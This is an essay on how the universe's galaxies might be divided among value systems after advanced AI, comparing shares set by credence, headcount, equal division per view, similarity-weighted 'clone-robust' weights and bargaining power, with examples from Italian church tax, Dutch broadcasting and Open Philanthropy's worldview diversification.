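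It might be better to treat the credences as measures of sympathy. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky considers people who disagree about the value of animals and would still disagree however much they learned. He suggests that choosing between their outlooks means deciding which sorts of people one most identifies and sympathises with. On this reading, Jane's 60% measures how strongly she is drawn to one way of caring about the world. She can still divide her money accordingly, but nobody is an expert on where her sympathies should lie, so there is little reason to let specialists set the shares for everyone. Averaging the whole public's sympathies would amount to counting how many people hold each view, while letting each person be split between several views.

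We could also treat a credence as a prediction. Someone can think there is a 30% chance that she would embrace Buddhist ethics after years of careful thought, and there may be a fact about whether she would, even if there are no facts about ethics. But the prediction would concern only her, so it would give other people no reason to let Buddhists direct 30% of the galaxies.

Karnofsky also offers an argument for dividing resources that doesn't depend on credences. People with different values might agree, before they know how much each of them will own, that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the others must spend some of it on what the others care about. He suggests that, for some causes, spending ten times as much may accomplish only about twice as much. If so, someone with ten times what her own cause can use well could give away nine tenths of it and still achieve about half as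 much for that cause, while the other causes would gain a great deal.

People with linear views would have no such reason to agree, because they are indifferent between a gamble for everything and a guaranteed share of the same expected size. The argument appeals mainly to people with satiable views. It also doesn't depend on which views are more credible, so it doesn't support basing shares on credence.

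### How one foundation splits its budget

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, explains in his post why the organisation practises "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that it finds highly plausible. A worldview in this sense is broader than a value system because it also includes disputed beliefs about facts and about how to weigh evidence.

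His main example shows how much can depend on such beliefs. In 2016, the estimated cost of saving a year of human life through malaria nets was about \$100. Campaigns to free hens from cages could produce the equivalent of an extra year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, but no good if hens don't suffer in a way that matters.

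Part of Karnofsky's case for spreading money across worldviews would satisfy someone who maximises expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget produces 5 units of value if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any other. An even split then produces $5 + 9 = 14$ units. If returns diminish so that ten times the money only doubles the value, spending the whole budget on the best one produces 10. But this is a reason to split the budget only while returns diminish, and they never do for a linear view, which values each additional galaxy as much as the last.

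Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy as an apparent example of Proportionality in practice, but its budgets have not followed that formula. Karnofsky wrote that diversifying didn't commit it to any particular division. In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of its available capital for work on the long-term future and about 10% for straightforward charity. It also planned to spend at least \$50 million a year on policy and the same on scientific research, for various practical reasons. Staff would estimate the key quantities and discuss their differences, but the funders would make the final decision. Their credences counted because it was their money.

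Once each worldview has a budget, the budgets' managers can bargain. A team that thinks the next few years will be critical for AI might borrow from a global health team and promise to repay the money later. Teams with different forecasts could also bet on how quickly AI will advance. Lending is risky because the borrower's funding may collapse, or the borrower may decide that a new emergency matters more than repayment. A central funder can enforce repayment, but holders of rival views who had agreed to divide the universe would need some other authority to enforce their deals.

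Coefficient Giving's current account, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation generally allocates money according to how credible or well-supported it finds each worldview overall, though it says it has no precise formula. It acknowledges that this won't achieve the most good by any single standard, and it might choose differently if one worldview came to seem overwhelmingly better. Its main reason for this approach is that people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about values, and no neutral scale exists for comparing their answers.

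In practice, Coefficient Giving sometimes compares worldviews anyway. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over \$1 billion in 2025 and still faces some budget decisions in which one worldview's gain is another's loss. The letter also describes a long-standing effort to make the last dollar do about as much good in one cause as in another, mostly within cause areas but sometimes across them. Doing that across worldviews requires a common measure of good, which Coefficient Giving doubts exists.

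## Should shares follow the number of people who hold a view?

No one alive made the galaxies or did anything to earn one. If no one has a better claim than anyone else, the obvious division is to give each person an equal portion, about two and a half galaxies, to use as they see fit. Each view's share would then match the fraction of people who hold it.

Someone might accept that people have equal claims to a good life but deny that this entitles them to equal control over distant galaxies, which nobody needs for a good life. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that galaxies are unnecessary, arguing that more energy and computing power ultimately allow a longer life, so a person with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand. This argument will persuade only people who want to live for trillions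 of years. A more general reply is that somebody is going to control the distant galaxies, and those who get less are owed a reason. Having been lucky enough to work at an AI company is a poor reason for someone to get more. A better reason is the claim that some views are more likely to be true, which equal shares don't take into account.

### Equal votes, equal incomes and equal portions

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes treating people as equals when setting the goals of a superintelligent AI. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers who build it deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Nobody else would advise the programmers to listen to Dennis,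 and people who can't ask to be favoured in his place have little to recommend except a rule that treats everyone alike.

A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives everyone alive equal weight, including infants and members of tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead mainly because "everyone alive" is a simple line that includes everybody in the current political process. A commenter on the page was unconvinced and listed people who could argue for other lines, including a traditionalist who wants to count everyone who has ever lived. The commenter added that equal weights are an odd way to avoid a conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator.

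Yudkowsky's proposal, however, produces one pooled decision in which stronger wishes count for more. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. On Arbital's account, a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could therefore prevent it everywhere, since most people would gain little from it. With equal portions, the same minority could protect animals in its own galaxies but would have to give up some of its resources to get them protected elsewhere. But Yudkowsky admits that under his scheme 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Equal portions would leave that 20% with a fifth of the galaxies.

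He considered giving every individual a separate wish and rejected it as a starting point. Humanity could begin with a collective decision and later choose to divide things up, but it couldn't easily undo a division, so any mistake in the rules for dividing would be permanent.

TechSpot quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wondering whether everybody might get a slice of the computing power of a future model, GPT-7, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. In the version described in eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, every person would get an equal allotment of part of the world's AI capacity and could pool it with other people's. People who hold the same view could then combine their allotments into a share for that view. The blogger Weeks quotes a later remark by Altman that he no longer believes in a universal basic income as much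 as he once did, and would prefer collective ownership of computing power, company shares "or something else". These are interview remarks with few details, and none of them concerns space.

People could receive equal incomes and still have very different amounts of control over the long-term future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a citizen's dividend rises from \$25,000 a person in 2033 to \$1.6 million in 2035. The scenario leaves the allocation of galaxies to a separate supplement, which discusses what type of auction to use.

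In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort proposals for universal redistribution largely by this kind of control. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, but other people own the machines that earn it. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the capital and distributes the returns. Universal basic capital gives each citizen assets and the voting rights attached to them. Only universal basic capital resembles giving people galaxies to direct. A believer with a basic income can donate to her church, but she has no say over what happens in the galaxy that funds her income.

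### People who hold more than one view

A headcount needs a rule for people who hold more than one view. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 are drawn to a religious ethic and to preserving nature, in the ratio 70 to 30. Another 30 are drawn to utilitarianism and to preserving nature, in the ratio 60 to 40. The last 10 care only about honouring their ancestors. One could count only each person's strongest view, or divide each person's count among the views they hold.

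| View | Share if only the strongest view counts | Share if fractions count |
|---|---|---|
| Religious ethic | 60% | 42% |
| Utilitarianism | 30% | 18% |
| Preserving nature | 0% | 30% |
| Honouring ancestors | 10% | 10% |

The share for preserving nature rises from zero to almost a third, because 90 people care about it but none of them puts it first. The ancestor-honourers keep their 10%, because none of them is divided between views.

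Counting only each person's strongest view is simpler, but it ignores most of what people believe and is unstable. If the 60 religious people each moved from 51% religious and 49% nature-loving to the reverse, that small change would move 60% of the universe from the religious view to the nature-loving one, compared with 1.2% under fractional counting.

A third possibility is to count a person once for every view she holds. In Japan, religious bodies together report well over 150 million followers, though the country has fewer than 125 million people, because many families have ties to both Shinto and Buddhism. If every tie counted in full, people with several ties would have more say than people with one, which is hard to reconcile with treating people as equals.

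Dividing each person's support among several views uses the same arithmetic as averaging everyone's credences, but the fractions could measure either how strongly she feels about each view or how much of her portion she decides to give it. Someone who feels strongly about preserving nature may think one untouched planet is enough, so she might give that aim a billionth of her portion and the rest to a linear view. If officials allocated galaxies by strength of feeling, they would give preservation 30% of the universe when its supporters wanted far less. Letting people divide their own portions avoids this and removes the need to measure feelings, although people could still misstate their wishes for strategic reasons.

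### Counting supporters in Italy and the Netherlands

Italy has used a headcount to divide public money among religions since 1990, under a 1985 law. The state sets aside eight thousandths of the revenue from personal income tax, the *otto per mille*. On their tax returns, people can choose the state, the Catholic Church or one of about a dozen other denominations. The money is pooled, and each choice counts equally, however much tax the person pays.

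Most taxpayers don't choose. The law divides their part of the money in proportion to the choices of those who do, which has the same effect as leaving them out of the count. In recent years roughly two in five taxpayers have made a choice, and about 70% of those chose the Catholic Church. The Church thus receives about 70% of the money, or around €1 billion a year, though about 28% of all taxpayers chose it.

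A rule like Italy's would matter far more for the universe, because few people have any opinion about what should happen in other galaxies. If only 1% of humanity stated one, that 1% would direct everything, and its members would probably be unusual in many other ways. Holding unclaimed portions back until their owners decide would be fairer, and galaxies slip out of reach so slowly that waiting would lose almost nothing for a very long time. A default would then be needed only for people who never decide.

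Italy also shows how much power there is in deciding who is on the list. A denomination normally needs an agreement with the state, approved by parliament, to take part. No Muslim organisation has one, so Muslims, one of Italy's largest religious minorities, can't direct any of the money to their own religion. If people could direct their portions to anything they liked, nobody would have this power.

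The Dutch system grew out of a society in which Catholics, Protestants and socialists each had their own schools, newspapers and broadcasters. A law of 1967 sorted broadcasters into three classes by number of members and gave broadcasters in those classes airtime in the ratio 5:3:1. Subscribers to a broadcaster's programme guide counted as members, so broadcasters had a reason to recruit people who wanted the television listings but had no interest in the broadcaster's outlook. TROS, which had no religious or political mission, grew quickly on light entertainment, and others copied it, a trend for which the Dutch coined the word *vertrossing*.

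To enter the system, a new broadcaster still needs 50,000 members, each paying a few euros a year, and two groups joined this way in 2022. But NPO, the body that coordinates the public channels, controls much of the programme money, and in 2023 an advisory committee recommended that the government stop using membership numbers to decide who may broadcast. People sign up for many reasons, and a cheap membership is weak evidence of conviction. The size classes added to the problem, since a few extra members could triple a broadcaster's airtime by lifting it from the lowest class to the middle one. Strictly proportional shares have no such thresholds, but each additional member still increases the share.

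### Popular views can be wrong

A view held by a billion people can be wrong, and many moral convictions that were once popular now look appalling. If the correct view values resources linearly and one person in 10,000 holds it, equal shares per person would give that view 2 million galaxies and leave 99.99% of the universe to projects that may be worth little.

Defenders of equal portions can agree with all of this. They hold that a view's adherents have a claim because they are people, whether or not they are right. This position is consistent, but it gives up on one of the main things many people want from the future. Anyone confident of an unpopular view has to accept a very large loss for the sake of fairness.

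Yudkowsky would reduce the loss by counting what people would want if they were better informed. He strongly dislikes the alternative of giving more weight to the wise and kind, which he thinks smacks of disenfranchisement. Somebody would have to define wisdom, and programmers who built in their own definition would be taking over the world by proxy. He also raises the possibility that even the best people alive aren't good enough. Their views would then need improving too, and a method that can improve theirs could improve everyone's.

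Better information may not be enough. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would be happy to create artificial minds and keep them as slaves. If everyone got an equal portion, they could do so in 18 billion galaxies. Arbital's remedy is to let the people who contributed to the AI project approve or reject the outcome that everyone's wishes produce. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the wishes that people would pursue with no regard for anyone else if they had unchecked power. This would prevent the atrocity, but only by giving a small group a veto in the kind of case where equal weight makes the most difference. A universal ban on slavery would be less arbitrary, but someone would have to impose it on the 90%. The only obvious justification for doing so is the claims of the slaves, who would be people too.

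### Births, converts and copies

If shares follow headcount, a view gains from anything that adds adherents, including higher birth rates. Suppose two views have 100 adherents each, all children keep their parents' view, and the first group doubles every generation while the second stays the same size. After three generations, the first has 800 members and its share has risen from 50% to 89%. Counting everyone on a fixed date would limit this, though people could still hurry to have children before then.

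The growth may be fair, because a rule that ignored the 700 additional people would treat them as less than equal. A group also can't count on keeping its children, who often abandon their parents' views. Missionary work has a similar defence, since trying to persuade people is a normal part of moral life. But each convert would bring two and a half galaxies, and the holders of a linear view would want every galaxy. They would have good reason to spend heavily on whatever recruits people fastest, including bribes and social pressure.

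Digital minds make the problem much worse. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that such minds could reproduce extremely quickly, because copying software takes far less time than raising a child. Suppose one person uploads her mind to a computer, and the number of copies doubles every day. After 33 days there would be about 8.6 billion of them. If each counted as a person, her view's share would have grown from one person's portion to more than half of the universe without her persuading anybody.

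A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* raised the problem of cloning, and the reply was that a person's clones could count as part of the same entity. All 8.6 billion copies would then share two and a half galaxies. Each copy would have about 30 stars if a galaxy has 100 billion, the figure used in *if stars were given out today*. The rule therefore wouldn't make anyone poor by ordinary standards.

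The rule works well at first, when the copies are identical. After a century of separate lives, they might disagree about almost everything, and it would be strange to treat them as one person because they share an origin. A sect could also easily evade the rule by designing a billion minds that share its doctrine but have different memories and personalities. The same forum reply suggested that forcibly aligning one's offspring might violate their rights, but a mind designed to be devout hasn't obviously been forced into anything, and religious parents already try to pass on their faith.

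A more robust rule would require anyone who creates a mind to provide for it from their own portion. Copying, designing or raising adherents would never increase a view's total share, whether or not the new minds resemble their makers. If the rule applied to ordinary families too, it would also remove the advantage of high birth rates. But people's portions would depend on who made them. A child with nine siblings would get less than an only child, and the equality that justified the scheme would hold only for the people alive when it began.

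Some digital minds may not be anyone's copies or children. If a company runs a million AI systems that deserve to count as people, giving each one a share could amount to giving the company a million shares, while refusing would deny them the equal standing that the argument relies on. Arbital's proposal starts with living humans and lets them decide whether to include others. That works if people decide together how to use the future's resources, because new members can join later. Once all the galaxies have been divided among owners, including anyone new means taking some back, unless some were kept in reserve.

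### When a state holds its people's portions

International agreements are usually made between governments, so an agreement to divide space by population might well give each state one portion per citizen. China has about 1.4 billion people, so it would receive about 3.5 billion galaxies. If the government held them, counting people equally would determine only the size of China's share, and a few leaders could decide what happens there, whatever the 1.4 billion believe. Those leaders could also have power over an enormous number of future inhabitants, perhaps forever if the agreement protected their control.

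Democracies would have a milder version of this problem. In a country of 100 million people where 60% hold one view and 40% another, the citizens' portions would total 250 million galaxies, and the majority could use all of them for its own view. The minority would lose the 100 million galaxies that its members would have directed themselves. Public wealth funds work similarly. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI policy paper proposes a nationally managed fund, seeded partly by AI companies. Trammell and Ho note that Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents while Norway's pays for public services, but in both cases the state decides how to manage the capital.

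The obvious answer is to give the portions directly to individuals. The main practical objection is that someone with two and a half galaxies can't easily settle them alone, and Trammell and Ho recognise that large funds can manage some investments more cheaply. But people who share a view could get the same savings without a state by pooling their portions in a trust, across borders if necessary.

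Legal ownership may mean little where the state can force its citizens to sign their portions over. To show how far tangible control could go, Trammell and Ho describe giving each citizen equipment with a "kill switch" that lets them redirect the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it. The power to switch off machines might replace workers' power to strike. They acknowledge that doing this badly would be immensely risky. A government that can force people to sign documents can probably also force them to hand over their switches.

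They also caution against too much fatalism, since rich countries continue to support the elderly and disabled, whose labour they don't consider very valuable. This shows that states will share income, but it is little evidence that an autocracy would let its citizens direct galaxies towards views its leaders oppose. If it refused, the other parties could hold its citizens' portions in trust until those citizens were free to choose. But the autocracy's rulers would have little reason to sign such an agreement, and the more powerful they were, the harder it would be to go ahead without them.

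## Should every value system get an equal share, and how would they be counted?

Dividing galaxies by headcount would give about 5 billion to a view held by a quarter of humanity and about 2,500 to a view with a thousand adherents. People who favor equal shares would object that a view's popularity doesn't measure its worth. If there were fifty views, they would give each one 400 million galaxies, regardless of how many people hold it.

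### Reasons for treating views alike

Whoever divides the universe arguably shouldn't take sides between doctrines. Tideman (1987) defines a precise version of this requirement for voting in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, where a rule is neutral if swapping two candidates' places on every ballot also swaps their results. By analogy, if two views exchanged all their followers, they should exchange shares too. Equal shares meet this condition, but so do shares based on the number of followers, because a large view would lose its advantage along with its followers. Neutrality therefore leads to equal shares only if the number of followers is irrelevant, and people disagree about whether it is.

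Protecting small minorities is a better reason for equal shares, at least when the minority holds a linear view. A satiable view with a thousand adherents needs no more than the 2,500 galaxies it would get from a headcount. A linear view held by one person in 10,000 would get 2 million galaxies from a headcount and 400 million from an equal division among fifty views. If that view were correct and the other projects were worthless, equal division would make the future 200 times as good as a headcount would. Equal shares therefore offer some insurance against popular mistakes, but the protection depends on how many views are counted. With 50,000 views, each would get only 400,000 galaxies, a fifth of what this view would get from a headcount. A view gains from equal shares among $N$ views only if fewer than one person in $N$ holds it.

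Someone who sees no better evidence for one view than for another might appeal to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to rank. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) similarly argue that when all the items in a collection, such as the tasks in a benchmark, are equally different from one another, the principle of maximum entropy requires weighting them equally. Entropy measures how evenly weight is spread, so maximising it avoids favouring any item without a reason.

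But some views are more alike than others. Two schools of utilitarianism have far more in common with each other than with ancestor worship. The argument from indifference also makes equal shares a special case of division by credence, so the shares would stop being equal once somebody found a good argument for one of the views.

### A view with three adherents

Suppose three friends hold one of the fifty views and a billion people hold another. Each view gets 400 million galaxies. That is about 133 million for each friend and 0.4 for each member of the larger group, so each friend's share is about 333 million times as large.

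A defender could answer that the galaxies belong to the view and that the three friends don't get any richer. But the billion people are more likely to object to what happens in the galaxies than to the friends' wealth, so it makes little difference to them whether the friends benefit personally.

Defenders of equal shares also have to decide whether to count views that nobody holds. If the number of adherents is irrelevant, the view that the universe should contain as many spirals as possible has as good a claim as Catholicism, and anyone can invent more views like it. Requiring at least one adherent would exclude most of them. But then a view would gain 400 million galaxies with its first adherent and nothing with the next billion, which is a strange way to value people's convictions. A higher threshold, like the 50,000 members that a new Dutch broadcaster needs, would create the same jump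 at a different number. Minimum shares and square-root rules would soften the contrast, but only by giving some weight to the number of adherents.

### Splitting a view to enlarge its share

Even people who accept equal shares need a way to count views. Suppose three views each get a third of the galaxies, and the followers of one then divide into three sects over a minor point. There are now five views with a fifth each, so the sects together get three fifths and the other two views have each dropped from a third to a fifth, although nobody has joined or left the original group. If it had divided into ten sects, they would together get ten twelfths, or 83%. If two of the three sects merged again, the group's combined share would fall from three fifths to a half.

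If each Christian denomination counted as a separate view, Christians would gain a larger share of the future whenever a group broke away to form a new one. OMSC (2025), a centre for the study of world Christianity, estimates that the number of denominations grew from 2,000 in 1900 to 50,000 in 2025. It attributes much of the growth to schisms within Protestantism, the rise of Pentecostalism and the founding of indigenous churches. The Lausanne Movement's *What is Polycentric Christianity?* gives a forecast of 64,000 for 2050.

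Most of these figures come from the Center for the Study of Global Christianity. People dispute them mainly because the total depends on what counts as a denomination, according to WorldAtlas. The total includes thousands of small independent churches, especially in Africa and Asia. The blogger joe105, in *How many Protestant denominations are there?*, complains that the researchers count a church once for every country it operates in, so Roman Catholicism appears 238 times. The blog also quotes an edition of the figures that gives three levels of detail: 6 major groups, 300 traditions and 33,000 denominations. If there were also ten non-Christian views and every view got an equal share, Christians would get 37.5% of the universe if officials counted major groups, 97% if they counted traditions and 99.97% if they counted denominations.

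People also disagree about who counts as Christian. *How Many Christian Denominations Are There?* objects that the total includes Mormons and Jehovah's Witnesses, who reject the Trinity. If all of Christianity counted as one view, excluding these groups would disadvantage other Christians, because each excluded group could claim a full share of its own.

Better record-keeping wouldn't solve the problem of counting value systems, because a denomination isn't a value system. Pew Research Center (2011) reports that the Center for the Study of Global Christianity has membership data from about 41,000 organisations. Two of these churches may differ over who appoints the clergy but agree entirely about what to do with the long-term future, while members of a single large church may disagree about almost everything relevant to that future.

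### When are two views the same?

Counting institutions spares officials from interpreting anyone's beliefs, but it leaves out people who have no institution, such as most utilitarians. The alternatives are to compare what views recommend or the grounds for their recommendations.

Imagine four groups with plans for the galaxies. Religious conservationists want to leave them untouched because God made them. Secular conservationists want the same because they think wild nature is valuable in itself. Two groups of utilitarians both want as much happiness as possible, but one would fill the galaxies with digital minds, while the other doubts that computers can feel anything and would fill them with people and animals. If each view gets an equal share and views with the same recommendations count as one, the two conservationist groups merge and the utilitarians get two thirds of the galaxies.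 If views with the same grounds count as one, the utilitarians merge instead and the conservationists get two thirds.

Comparing recommendations seems more sensible for dividing resources, since the religious conservationists would use a second share the same way the secular ones would. But grounds affect how people respond to new information. The religious group might come to believe that God wants the galaxies settled, and the utilitarians might reunite if somebody proved that computers can be happy. We also can't expect experts to settle which comparison is right, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) reports much disagreement about what a moral theory is.

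Anyone who compares recommendations must also decide which cases to compare. Including every possible case would turn tiny differences into separate views. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. For example, one prioritarian might value a life with wellbeing $w$ at $w^{0.50}$ and another at $w^{0.51}$, and they would disagree about some imaginable choice. Infinitely many exponents are possible, so equal shares would leave each version with nothing.

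Philosophers met the same difficulty with My Favourite Theory, the rule that someone who is unsure about morality should follow the theory she finds most likely. In an example from Lloyd's paper for the Happier Lives Institute, a person has 1% credence in each of 98 theories that all rank option A best and option B worst, and 2% credence in another theory that ranks them the other way round. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose B, although she is 98% sure that it's the worst thing she could do. If the 98 theories counted as one, she should choose A.

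Gustafsson and Torpman proposed a principle in 2014 for deciding which theories to count together. As Gustafsson (2022) restates it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the decision-maker is certain she will never face a choice where they give different instructions. The test therefore ignores disagreements about purely imaginary cases.

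MacAskill objected by describing someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure how much extra weight the worse off should get. She divides her credence among many versions, each of which she thinks is less likely than utilitarianism. The versions could imply different choices in some future case, so the principle treats them as separate theories. She should therefore follow utilitarianism under My Favourite Theory, even when every version of prioritarianism implies that she should do otherwise.

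Gustafsson replies that the objection needs one of two assumptions. One is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but following that rule can lead someone through a series of choices that leaves her worse off. The other is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. If they do, he says, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory could use it. That may be true, but his reply doesn't provide a way to group them. Most people would put the versions of prioritarianism together without being able to say which theories fall outside the group.

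The principle works even less well for dividing the universe. Nobody could be certain that two versions of a view would agree about all of billions of galaxies over billions of years, so nearly every version would count separately. Prioritarians would now benefit from their disagreements, because a hundred versions of their view would get 99% of the universe and a single version of utilitarianism would get 1%.

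Gustafsson himself has given up My Favourite Theory, though for a different reason. Imagine someone who is evenly split between two theories and knows that she is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She doesn't know which. Afterwards she will choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory she has come to favour and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory always tells her to take the risk. But if either theory is true, the chance that the argument will support it is 60%, so the expected value of taking the risk is

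$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$$

Under both theories, therefore, she should plan to take the safe option before she reads anything. This counts against always following the most likely theory, but not against any particular way of telling theories apart. Gustafsson still defends the 2014 principle in a footnote.

### Discounting near-duplicates

When Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl, Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Later, as an economist, he worked out which voting rules would have kept this tactic from working. He defined clones as two or more candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, with no outsider between or tied with them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of the group wins, or whether any particular outsider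 does. The alternative vote, which eliminates the candidate in last place and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, has this property. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to Tideman, Michelle would have beaten him under this rule by 23 votes to 13.

Similar views help each other under equal shares, unlike the similar candidates in that election, but much the same remedy could work. Officials could ask people to rank the views and then give each set of clones a single share to divide among its members. A view's supporters would then gain nothing by splitting it into sects, as long as everyone ranked the new sects next to each other.

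Among eight billion people, though, somebody would surely rank an outside view between two sects, and the sects would then no longer be clones under Tideman's definition. Berriaud and Wattenhofer call properties of this kind very brittle, since they guarantee nothing once a copy differs slightly from the original. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) attributes to Laslier an even stricter definition, which requires every voter to be indifferent between the clones. Members of rival sects are seldom indifferent between them.

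Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, treat similarity as a matter of degree instead. Their main example is a news feed that somebody floods with variations of one message, but their method applies to anything with measurable distances. A simple version has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of views, and choose a threshold beyond which views count as unrelated.
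2. Pick a radius between zero and the threshold, and link all views that are no further apart than the radius. Put two views in the same group if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other views. Give every group an equal weight, and divide it equally among the group's members.
3. Repeat this for every radius up to the threshold, and average the results.

Take the earlier example of five views: A, B and the sects C1, C2 and C3. Suppose C1 and C2 are 1 unit apart, C3 is 2 units from each of them, and all other distances are 9. The threshold is 5.

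| Radius | Views grouped together | A | B | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 to 2 | C1, C2 | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2 to 5 | C1, C2, C3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Average | | 29% | 29% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The last range of radii is three times as wide as each of the others, so it gets three times the weight in the average. The sects together get 42% of the universe, compared with 60% if each counts fully and 33% if they count as one view. C3 gets slightly more than the other sects because it is more distinctive.

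Founding more sects has a limited effect. If all the sects stay within 2 units of one another, they form a single group at every radius from 2 to 5, so they get a third of the weight over three fifths of the range. Even if they got all the weight over the remaining two fifths, their total couldn't exceed 60%, whereas a hundred sects would get 98% under equal shares. If the sects were all within 0.1 units of one another, their limit would be just under 35%, so splitting over trivial differences would add almost nothing to the third they would get as one group.

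Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. People can design variants that fall just beyond the threshold, where each gets full weight. The method also discounts honest agreement. In a small simulation, an attacker added 20 variants of one message to a feed of 26 posts, six of which were similar posts by independent users. The method greatly reduced the attacker's influence, but it also reduced that of the six similar posts. Likewise, if several cultures arrived at similar ethics without any contact, the method would shrink their combined share because they agree, even though such agreement is arguably evidence that they are right.

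The shares also depend on who measures the distances. Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice open and say only that it should be transparent and agreed. Agreement would be hard to reach, because the followers of every view would want large distances within their own family and small ones between their rivals. In the example, if a committee decided that A and B were the same view, the sects' total would rise from 42% to 58%.

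A natural measure of the distance between two views would be how badly one view's holders would do if the other's holders used their galaxies. But the method requires the distance from A to B to equal the distance from B to A, and with this measure the two can differ. A hedonist might be delighted with a galaxy of happy believers, while a believer might see little point in a galaxy of happy atheists. The committee would have to average the two judgments or choose between them. It could instead let the public rate how similar the views are, but the largest groups would have the most influence over the ratings, so the division would again depend on how many people hold each view, which it was meant to ignore.

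### Which scores survive a split?

A rule can avoid the splitting problem without measuring similarity, but only if it counts people proportionally. Suppose that a view with $n$ adherents has a positive score $f(n)$, and that its share is its score divided by the total of all scores. A view with $a + b$ adherents then splits into one view with $a$ and another with $b$. Let $R$ be the total score of the other views. An outside view with $m$ adherents has the same share before and after the split only if

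$$\frac{f(m)}{f(a+b) + R} = \frac{f(m)}{f(a) + f(b) + R}$$

This requires $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$. If the equation holds for every split, then $f(2) = f(1) + f(1) = 2f(1)$, $f(3) = f(2) + f(1) = 3f(1)$, and so on, giving $f(n) = n f(1)$. So the score must be proportional to the number of adherents. Any proportional score also satisfies the equation, so neither splits nor mergers change the family's total. The same reasoning applies to people who divide their support between views, since two half-adherents must together score as much as one whole adherent.

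Equal shares fail because every view scores 1, so a view that splits in two raises its combined score from 1 to 2. Clone-robust weights avoid this by using how similar views are as well as numbers, so someone must choose the distances between them.

Dividing a theory into versions doesn't change its total credence, just as dividing a group doesn't change its total headcount, because the versions share the theory's credence between them. But this no longer holds if someone uses the principle of indifference to give every theory on her list the same probability. Each new version of utilitarianism she thought of would then make utilitarianism as a whole seem more likely.

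## Should shares reflect bargaining power?

A group that could probably seize most of the galaxies by force might refuse a share based on the number of its supporters, even if that share was fair, and nobody could make it accept. Setting shares by bargaining power avoids this problem because the group would get at least as much as it could expect from fighting. The shares then depend on what each party would get if talks failed (the disagreement point) and on how the parties divide whatever an agreement saves them.

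### Dividing what a war would destroy

Suppose the holders of two linear views compete for all reachable resources, which count as one unit. Without an agreement, the first group would get $d_1$ and the second would get $d_2$. If fighting wastes resources, then $d_1 + d_2 < 1$, and the groups can save a surplus of $1 - d_1 - d_2$ by agreeing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) reviews two well-known ways to divide such gains.

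One is Nash bargaining, which chooses the shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ that maximise the product of the gains:

$$(x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$$

Measuring one party's gains on a scale ten times as large wouldn't change the solution, so nobody has to compare how much is at stake for different views. The weighted version gives the first party a bargaining weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and maximises

$$(x_1 - d_1)^{\alpha}(x_2 - d_2)^{1-\alpha}$$

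Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the best outcomes the parties could hope for, then

$$\frac{x_1 - d_1}{U_1 - d_1} = \frac{x_2 - d_2}{U_2 - d_2}$$

For two linear views, the weighted Nash solution has a simple form. The shares add up to 1, so $x_2 = 1 - x_1$. Taking the logarithm of the weighted product and setting its derivative to zero gives

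$$\frac{\alpha}{x_1 - d_1} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1 - x_1 - d_2}$$

and solving for $x_1$ gives

$$x_1 = d_1 + \alpha(1 - d_1 - d_2)$$

Each party gets its disagreement payoff plus a fraction of the surplus equal to its weight.

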